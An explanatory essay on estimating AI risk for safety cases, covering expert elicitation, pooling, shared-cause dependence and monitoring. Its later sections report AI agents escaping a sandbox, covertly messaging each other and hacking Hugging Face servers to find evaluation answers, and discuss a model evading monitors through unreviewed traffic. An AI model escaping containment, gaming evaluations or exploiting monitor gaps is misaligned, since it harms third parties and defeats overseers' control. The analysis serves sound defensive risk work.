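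The team first writes a question that can be read only one way. For example, "If a model as capable as our current one makes 1,000 serious attempts to reach the internet from this version of the sandbox, each lasting up to 48 hours, how many will succeed?" is much better than "How secure is the sandbox?" The team also collects evidence for the experts to review, including the clean trials and any near misses.

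Each expert then writes down an estimate alone, before hearing anyone else's, so that nobody can simply follow the most senior person in the room. Experts usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, with a short reason.

Next the team members see each other's figures and discuss them to find out whether they understood the question in the same way and whether anyone knows something the others don't. They do not have to agree, and a facilitator who pushes them into agreement will lose information about how uncertain the group is.

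After the discussion, each expert privately gives a second estimate. The facilitator then combines the second estimates by a formula.

### Weighting and pooling

The simplest formula gives every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they do on questions whose answers the facilitator knows and they do not. Suppose each expert gets 20 such questions from the same field. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the intervals should contain about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the 20 true answers.

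Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. To calculate it, let *sᵢ* be the share of true answers that fell into interval *i* and *pᵢ* the share that should have. The quantity

2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of questions, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated, and the score is the probability of a value at least that large. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 is slightly overconfident and scores about 0.62. One whose answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 has missed half the truths with ranges meant to catch 90% of them, and scores about 0.00014.

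Cooke multiplies this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who gives enormous ranges can be well calibrated but useless. The product is the expert's weight, and the facilitator can set it to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. In the example, calibration alone gives the first expert more than 4,000 times the second one's weight.

The method depends on good test questions. Someone who accurately predicts how many login attempts a firewall will block may be bad at predicting what a new model will do to a sandbox. The containment team could use the results of past red-team exercises that the experts have not seen, but those exercises involved weaker models, and there may be fewer than 20 of these results.

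Suppose the team has no good test questions and gives its three experts equal weight. Their second estimates of the chance that a serious attempt escapes are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is

(0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1)/3 = 0.037,

and the geometric mean is

(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.01.

The two methods, applied to the same experts' answers, give figures that differ by a factor of nearly four. If the company's limit for this barrier is 2%, the sandbox passes under only one of them.

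The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. Suppose three experts estimate 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, giving a mean of 0.037. Raising the highest estimate to 0.2 raises the mean to 0.070, but lowering the lowest to 0.00001 barely changes it. The geometric mean changes by the same factor whether an estimate rises or falls tenfold, so the same reduction in the lowest estimate cuts it from 0.01 to about 0.002. If any expert answers zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

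The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean depends on why the experts disagree. If each expert has a different theory of how the sandbox works, and each theory has a one in three chance of being right, the probability of an escape equals the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If the experts share a theory but make random errors in applying it, with overestimates by a factor of ten as common as underestimates by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is closer to the truth. In a safety case, the first situation seems more common and excessive optimism usually does more harm than excessive pessimism, so the arithmetic mean is the better default. The team should choose the formula before it sees the estimates. It should also report all three estimates with the pooled one, because a reader who gets only "0.01" cannot tell that one expert expects one escape in every ten attempts.

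### Expert estimates of AI risk

Murray and colleagues tried to connect benchmark scores, which developers have plenty of, to the probability of real harm. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into a large American company by email, installs malware and steals data or money. They asked how likely the group was to succeed at one step, creating and deploying its malware once it had got in by email. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without help from an AI model.

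The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues picked five, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' model could solve, then estimated the criminals' chance of success. They had 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

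The experts put the chance at 30–35% with a model from early 2025 and at 40–65% with one that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered for every puzzle, but two of those had misread the question, so their answers were discarded. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

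The experts discussed their estimates in two separate groups. On the second puzzle, which took humans 42 minutes, the first group's estimates ranged from 35% to 55% before discussion and from 35% to 45% after it. The second group's ranged from 25% to 30% before and were all 27% or 28% after. The experts in each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages only shrank from about 16 percentage points to 14. If there had been only one group, its members would have thought they had converged on the answer.

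The groups disagreed about what a model's success on puzzles shows about its usefulness to criminals. The first thought that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is messy in ways that puzzles are not, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. More puzzles would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly measure how much a model improves people's performance on the real task.

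The experts also asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Several based their answers on different assumptions. A containment team would have the same problem with the word "serious" in "serious attempt".

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach from one step to a whole risk model, again with the IDEA protocol. Such a model can have tens of unknown quantities, and the experts estimate each one for five levels of AI capability. With 20 quantities, each expert must make 100 estimates, which would take 25 hours at the pace of the malware workshop. The experts therefore complete the two rounds in their own time over a longer period, and each gives a range as well as a best guess. Busy experts will not repeat this for every new model, which is one reason researchers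 have begun to try language models as substitutes.

### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Elicitation can make a group's estimate more careful, but it cannot show whether another group would have reached the same figure. The European Union funded a direct test of this, the ASSURANCE project, between 1998 and 2001. Seven experienced teams, from safety agencies, research institutes, a consultancy and a university in six countries, each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. They had the same documents, visited the site together and could question the staff. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reported the results.

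Six of the teams estimated how often each accident on a list would happen, and their estimates differed by factors of up to 25,000. The coordinators found that many of the differences arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently. For a particular 10-inch pipe, one team had considered 10 metres of it and others up to 900. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20. The coordinators then specified the lengths, hours and numbers of deliveries, and the teams calculated again.

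| Accident | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, first round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 42 | 26 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The disagreement nearly disappeared for the 10-inch pipe but hardly shrank for the truck's unloading arm. One team had divided the unloading arm accident into four causes, including a truck driving off while still connected, and could find published failure data for only one of them. It guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated its estimate. Without that team, the estimates differ by a factor of about 40.

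Lauridsen and colleagues describe the spread in the second round as basically one to two orders of magnitude, apart from the truck's arm. That is generous, since the estimates for the ship's arm still differ by a factor of several hundred and those for the truck's tank moved further apart. They also mention an earlier European exercise in which each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. A team that reports "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" is describing its own uncertainty, and a second team's estimate might well fall outside that range.

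The teams agreed much better on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. In the first round, all six placed a burst truck tank at or near the bottom of the list, although one later raised its figure enough to end that agreement. Such estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to which part of a plant to improve first, but a much weaker basis for claiming that a risk is below a limit.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident, rather than estimating frequencies. It ranked the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents. Its method did not account for how strong each barrier was. An AI safety case has the same defect if it lists four safeguards without estimating how often each one fails.

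Estimates of the damage varied too. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the concrete wall around it holds, and one assumed that 40% of the roof fails. For a burst pressurised tank, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1% of the people exposed ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, so a town's planning maps would have been very different depending on which team it had hired.

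### Engineers and managers at NASA

Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, NASA's managers had a stake in the answer. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

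The engineers' figures had some basis in flight records. The range safety official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and believed special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be close to 1.

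Richard Feynman made his own rough estimate for the shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. Many of the known problems had apparently been solved, but he thought it reasonable to expect at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds works out to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unfixed problems.

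Estimates of the chance that a shuttle engine would fail varied widely, even among engineers. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center at 1 in 300, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, at 1 in 10,000, and management at 1 in 100,000. The low figures came from the people with the most to lose from a high one, although Rocketdyne's engineers were presumably as competent as NASA's.

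The shuttle's flight record was too short to settle the argument. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, so the managers could cite only 24 successful flights. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%. If the true rate was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%.

But on several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint. The failure of such a joint destroyed Challenger. Likewise, if the model got through two of three network barriers in five of the containment team's 60 clean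 trials, the team should report that along with the zero failures.

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68 flights. If management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million.

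## Combining the estimates of several teams

Suppose each of the four teams protecting the training run now has a component estimate it is willing to defend. Someone still has to combine the four into a system estimate. The arithmetic is short, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more because it depends on what each team assumed about the other three.

The numbers in this example are invented. The alignment team gives a probability of 0.02 that the model makes a harmful attempt during the run. The containment team gives a probability of 0.05 that the sandbox fails if the model makes such an attempt. The monitoring team gives a probability of 0.1 that no alert goes out in time if the attempt gets out of the sandbox. The response team gives a probability of 0.1 that it acts too late if an alert goes out in time.

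After an escape, harm can follow in two ways. Either monitoring misses the attempt, with probability 0.1, or monitoring catches it and the response is too late, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up to 0.19. The system estimate is

0.02 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.00019,

or about 1 in 5,300 per run. A company with 500 independent runs a year would have about a 9% chance of at least one harmful run.

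Perfect monitoring would only reduce the probability of harm from 0.19 to 0.1, because the response team would still be late one time in ten. The monitoring team could report a large improvement in its own figure while the probability of harm fell by less than half.

### What each estimate has to assume

Multiplying the figures gives the right answer, whether or not the events are independent, as long as each figure is conditional on the failures before it. The sandbox's 0.05 has to be the probability of failure when the model makes a serious attempt, and the monitoring team's 0.1 has to be the probability of a miss when the model has made a serious attempt and escaped.

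A team that measures its part in isolation can supply an accurate figure that is wrong for the system estimate. The monitoring team might plant bad actions in ordinary runs and find that it misses 10% of them. But the attempts that get past the sandbox are probably harder to detect than the average planted action. They are more likely to come from a capable model using a method nobody expected, perhaps on a machine whose logs the monitors don't read. If monitoring misses 40% of those attempts instead of 10%, the system estimate rises from 0.00019 to 0.00046.

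The alignment team's estimate comes first in the chain, so it isn't conditional on any earlier failure, but it still depends on the setting in which it was measured. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. An alignment team that measured attempts in the product could therefore give people planning an evaluation a figure that is far too low.

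An attempt rate taken from tests can also be too high. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how they are being graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because those that did better in the tests tended to do better in real use.

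If the teams can supply only figures measured in isolation, the combined probability can't be narrowed down much. Suppose the model makes an attempt in 2% of runs, the sandbox would fail in 5%, and monitoring and response together would fail in 19%. All three could coincide in anywhere from 0% to 2% of runs. Multiplying the figures gives 0.019%, which is correct if the three are independent, but the highest possible value is about 100 times larger.

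### A shared cause

Failures are dependent when one makes another more or less likely. This dependence often comes from a shared cause, a single condition that weakens several components at once. Suppose that, with probability 0.01, someone makes a rushed change to the training setup before a run. The change introduces tasks that the model can complete only by breaking out, loosens the sandbox, and cuts off some of the logs that the monitors read. The model is then certain to attempt a breakout, containment fails with probability 0.5, and monitoring misses the attempt with probability 0.5. The change doesn't affect the response team, whose probability of failure stays at 0.1.

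With the rushed change, the probability of harm is

1 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275.

The system estimate has to cover runs with and without the change, so it becomes

0.99 × 0.00019 + 0.01 × 0.275 = 0.0029,

roughly 15 times the original figure. About 94% of the risk now comes from the 1% of runs with the rushed change.

No single team would notice this from its own data, as the averages for each component show.

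| | Ordinary run | Run with the rushed change | Average over all runs | Given the earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model makes an attempt | 0.02 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Containment fails | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.20 |
| Monitoring misses | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| Response is too late | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Harm, from the figures above** | 0.00019 | 0.275 | 0.00031 | 0.0029 |

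A containment team that tests its sandbox in a representative sample of runs would see it fail 5.5% of the time instead of 5%, a difference that could easily be noise. Multiplying all the teams' averages would give 0.00031, still about nine times too low. The correct conditional figures are much higher because runs with the rushed change are heavily overrepresented among the failures. They account for a third of all attempts and more than 80% of all escapes. The sandbox fails in 20% of the attempts that actually occur, and monitoring misses 43% of the escapes.

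The shared cause also changes what the company should fix. If the containment team halves its failure rate in ordinary runs, the total risk falls by only about 3%. Halving the probability of a rushed change cuts the total nearly in half, but preventing rushed changes may not be any of the four teams' job.

The risk over a year depends on whether rushed changes affect runs separately or all together, as a shared sandbox flaw would. If each of 500 runs has its own 1% chance of a rushed change, the probability of at least one harmful run is about 77%. If there is instead a 1% chance that one rushed change affects all 500 runs, that probability is about 10%.

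Engineers at nuclear plants had a similar problem with duplicate pumps and valves. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed a correction which assumes that a fixed fraction of a component's failures, called beta, also disables its duplicate. If each of two pumps fails one time in 100 and beta is 10%, both fail about one time in 1,000, whereas independent pumps would both fail one time in 10,000. Nuclear operators can estimate beta from records of pumps that failed together. AI developers have few such records, and a sandbox and a monitor are not duplicates of each other, so any beta for them would be mostly guesswork. Even so, a guess of 10% is probably closer to the truth than zero, which a company implicitly assumes when it multiplies figures measured in isolation.

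### Programs that fail together

Keeping teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. Software engineers tried this approach in the 1970s and 1980s with N-version programming, the majority vote among separately written programs that Butler and Finelli rejected. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs' failures would still be dependent even if the teams never spoke to each other.

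Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. For an input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on it, if the program is picked at random from all those that competent teams might have written. This is the input's difficulty. Two programs picked independently both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system receives gives

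P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*).

The first term is the squared mean, which an engineer would get by assuming independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.05, and the other 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.55. A single program then fails on 10% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1% of inputs, but they actually do so on 3.25%, almost all of them hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that this excess grows as difficulty varies more. Eckhardt and Lee still derived a condition under which several versions are better than one.

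John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

The programs were quite reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed together. The published counts imply that when one program failed on an input, another picked at random had nearly a 2% chance of failing on it too, compared with the average of 0.07%. Some of the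 programmers had misunderstood the same piece of geometry. Others had made unrelated mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict.

Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who had pioneered N-version programming, and his colleagues disputed the experiment. They argued that the students had not followed the strict development rules the method requires, and that 200 tests were too few to weed out bad programs. They had seen far fewer shared failures in their own experiments. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, because engineers were using that assumption to claim very high reliability. They had not claimed that the method brings no benefit. In their own data, a majority vote among three programs failed about 19 times less often than a single program, on average. If failures had been independent,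 it would have failed more than 600 times less often.

Better development rules would presumably reduce the number of shared failures, so the critics had a point about the size of the effect. But the rules would remove the dependence altogether only if they made every input equally difficult. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field and found clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement about how much and no easy way to tell how reliable a particular system is.

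A sandbox and a monitor are less alike than two versions of the same program. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to components built by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. For example, an attack that tries thousands of ways out might have a good chance of escaping the sandbox but be easy for the monitor to spot, while a slow and careful attack might be hard to spot but rarely get out. The two barriers together would then do better than if they failed independently. However, this average assumes a fixed mix of attacks, and a model that can choose its method has reason to look for one that beats both barriers.

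Teams at one AI company also have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students, since they use the same infrastructure and probably plan for the same list of attacks. Their monitors may also be built from the same models they watch. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two other models, although OpenAI had also optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. If a monitor based on Sol watches Sol, it could share Sol's blind spots.

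### Dividing a limit into budgets

A company can also run the calculation in reverse. Management sets a limit on the system's risk, someone divides that limit among the teams, and each team has to show that its part of the system stays within its share. Civil aviation works this way. For a large airliner, any failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

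This figure comes from a rough division. Past records suggested that serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them.

The manufacturer divides the budget further among its suppliers. If losing control of the aircraft requires two independent hydraulic systems to fail in the same hour, each system is allowed to fail about once in 30,000 hours, which a supplier can demonstrate by testing. Independence makes the budgets much easier to meet, but manufacturers have to search for anything that could make both systems fail together, such as two hydraulic lines running through the same part of the tail. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10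 burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash landing killed 112 people.

Suppose the company with the training run sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per run. If the alignment team halves the rate of attempts to 0.01 and the other teams keep their ordinary figures, the product is 0.000095, just within the limit. All four teams can meet their budgets, but if the rushed change still has a 1% chance of happening, the actual risk is about 28 times the limit. A better plan would reserve part of the limit for shared causes. If the company reserves half, it can allow a rushed change as damaging as the one in the example in at most about one run in 5,500, and someone has to be responsible for keeping the rate that low.

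Aviation's method transfers poorly to AI. Airlines fly the same type of valve for millions of hours in similar conditions, so the supplier can compare the valve's failure record with its budget, but a version of a sandbox may last only weeks. The alignment team is in a worse position, because no test could show that it meets a very small budget in every setting the model will encounter. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot put a model in every possible environment. Aviation has no good answer for this kind of component either. For software, its guidance requires a stricter development process the more critical the software is, rather than a failure probability.

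Unlike a valve in an aircraft, a model trying to escape might look for the weakest barrier, so the teams cannot set their budgets as if its attempts were random and fell evenly on all the barriers. If the containment team closes nine of ten equally likely ways out, the failure rate falls by 90% for a model that picks at random, but it may hardly fall for a model that searches for the way still open.

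Finally, budgets need a numerical limit to divide among the teams, and the standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "sufficiently minimized", is not a number. Budgets could still help an AI company plan, by requiring each team to state what it is relying on the others to do, but meeting them would be weak evidence that the system is within its limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 all four kinds of barrier failed during one set of evaluations at OpenAI. The company was testing its models' hacking ability, mainly with a research model it never planned to release. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran them without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents escaped their sandbox, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face's servers, mostly to look for answers to the evaluation's tasks.

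The attempts were far more likely than in ordinary use. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards, including the system prompt and software that could reduce such behaviour more than a hundredfold. An increase of that size from the invented rate of 0.02 would make an attempt practically certain.

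Containment failed even though OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws in a service the sandbox depended on. Clean results in earlier tests were weak evidence that the sandbox would hold, because the new model was more capable and would put in far more effort.

Monitoring failed mostly because it wasn't running during these evaluations. OpenAI had monitors that read the models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Even an excellent estimate of how often the monitors missed something would have been useless here, since the probability of a miss is 1 when the monitor isn't running. Exemptions will remain tempting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the expanded monitoring adds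 an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. But on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool had raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the staff who investigated traced the activity to agents in the same evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

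OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents that drew them away from their goals. The impossible tasks were part of the evaluation, which was also why the customer safeguards were off and why the models had so much time to keep trying. The decision to run the evaluation this way was a shared cause, although "confluence" suggests chance. Anyone who multiplied the failure rates from ordinary conditions would have missed this shared cause.

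It probably weakened the response as well, because staff who see signs of hacking during a hacking evaluation can assume they are part of the evaluation. The invented example is too optimistic here because it leaves the response team's figure at 0.1 when the shared cause is present. Raising that figure to 0.9 gives a system estimate of 0.0049, which is 26 times the figure for ordinary runs.

OpenAI also had information that never reached the people who needed it. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant those messages were. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. A containment team that had known about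 the May incident would surely have raised its estimate of the probability that the sandbox would fail.

Another weakness of the four-team calculation is that it treats each run as a separate trial. In July, agents that were supposed to work separately used messages to pass on what they had found, so one agent's success made the next agent's success more likely. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". To allow for this, the company would have to estimate containment for all the agents running at the same time, rather than rely on a test of one agent.

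OpenAI now says that security controls must be independent of one another across prevention, detection and mitigation. This is a sensible aim, but Eckhardt and Lee's result is a reason not to assume that controls are independent because separate teams built them. The incident supports the structure of the shared-cause calculation more than any of its numbers, because a company cannot determine from one failure whether such conditions arise in 1% of runs or in 0.1%.

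### What one replay can show about a rate

After the incident, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity to find out whether better monitoring would have caught it. In August, OpenAI said its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published after the company had expanded the system, gives the lead time as more than 30 hours, with the alert coming about 30 minutes after the escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services".

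The replay is good evidence that the agents' records contained enough signs of trouble for a monitor to recognise early. This makes it much more plausible that leaving monitoring off was an important cause of the breach. The replay also shows that the response team would have had more than a day to act. Missing the worst incident in the company's history would have been a strong reason to distrust the new monitors.

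The replay gives almost no information about how often the monitors would miss a future escape, because it is one trial with no miss. Calculated as for the containment team's clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 95% (the shortcut 3/*n* doesn't work for so few trials), and Laplace's formula gives a best guess of one miss in three. Adding the real escape that the monitors caught in September makes two catches out of two, which lowers the upper bound only to about 78%. Even this count is too favourable, because it would leave out any escape that nobody noticed.

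The one trial wasn't a fair sample either. For its investigation of the incident, OpenAI had improved a monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the system in the replay benefited from that work, it was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. Diario TI points out that the reconstruction is OpenAI's own and that nobody has published an independent validation.

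An alert also has to reach someone who acts on it. False alarms are common enough that OpenAI does not send urgent alerts at all hours for everything it monitors. According to Diario TI, only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at any hour, while those about most other work wait for office hours. An alert about an evaluation like the one in July would presumably have to wait. With 30 hours to spare, a delay until the next morning might not have mattered, but a faster attack could be over by then. The alert of 27 June did reach people, but they looked into it and let the run continue. The replay cannot show whether a second alert would have changed their decision.

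A test with many cases would be more informative. In an earlier replay, OpenAI ran new safeguards on a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the set could not include misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, which matters most for a miss rate.

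METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the version of the monitoring that OpenAI used up to 21 July. They found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, Diario TI reports. A replay would not have revealed this problem. If 10% of the traffic goes unreviewed and the monitors miss 10% of the bad actions in the rest, the overall miss rate is 19%, assuming that bad actions are equally common in both parts. A model that knew about the gap could raise that rate by concentrating its bad actions in the unreviewed traffic. METR and Redwood did not assess the later changes, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses.

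To support the 0.1 in the four-team example, the monitoring team would need to show that its monitor caught all of about 30 escapes that were different enough to count as independent trials. Most of these would have to be staged, since no company should want that many real escapes. OpenAI tests its monitors on simulated attacks, synthetic transcripts and recorded incidents, but it did not give detection rates in its October account.

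## Doubt about the argument itself

The system estimate of 0.0029 per run depends on the assumptions that harm can happen only by getting past the four teams' barriers, that the rushed change is the only important shared cause, and that the arithmetic is correct. The earlier estimate of 0.00019 came from an argument that looked just as complete, but that argument left out the rushed change, which made the estimate about 15 times too low. The current argument may well have another omission that nobody has noticed.

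Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on condition that its own argument is sound. To get the chance of the catastrophe itself, a reader has to add the case in which the argument is unsound:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

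The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is unsound, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is unsound. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, so the report's calculation hardly affects the answer.

For the training run, suppose the company is 95% sure that its argument is sound and puts the risk per run at 0.05 if it isn't. The probability of harm is then

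0.0029 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0053.

Nearly half the risk now comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. The teams cannot remove that half by improving the barriers they know about, so the total would still be 0.0025 even if they cut the calculated risk to zero. The same correction would raise the earlier 0.00019 to 0.0027, 14 times as much, but would barely change a calculated risk of 10%. It matters most when the calculated risk is very low, which is when people find the calculation most reassuring.

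All the runs in a year rely on the same argument, so the 5% doubt about it applies once to the whole year, as with a shared sandbox flaw, and not separately to each run. If the argument is unsound, harm at some point in 500 runs is almost certain. If it is sound, the probability over the year is 77%. The yearly figure therefore rises only to 78%. Treating 0.0053 as an independent risk on each run would give 93%.

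One could object that an unsound argument could just as easily overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the calculated risk is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. This reply is weaker when the calculated risk is 0.0029. If the company overestimated how often people make rushed changes, for example, the true risk would be lower.

### Who could supply the two extra numbers

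A team is badly placed to estimate the chance that its own argument is unsound, because it has already fixed every mistake it knows about. A better starting point is how often careful work of a similar kind turns out to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they all received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. These rates make 99.9% confidence in a new argument hard to defend, although none of them comes from work much like a safety case for a training run. A company could get a more relevant rate from its own history. If reviewers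 later found serious errors in two of its last 40 approved cases, 5% would be a reasonable first guess, though probably too low because some errors go unnoticed.

It also helps to assess the theory, the model and the calculations separately. For the training run, the theory includes the belief that an AI's written reasoning reveals its intentions. The model describes an attempt as passing one barrier after another, and the calculations are arithmetic that an outside engineer could check in an afternoon. Only alignment researchers could say much about the theory.

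Even very capable people can make errors in their models. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. Errors also arise between teams. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones. Neither group would have found the mistake by checking only its own work.

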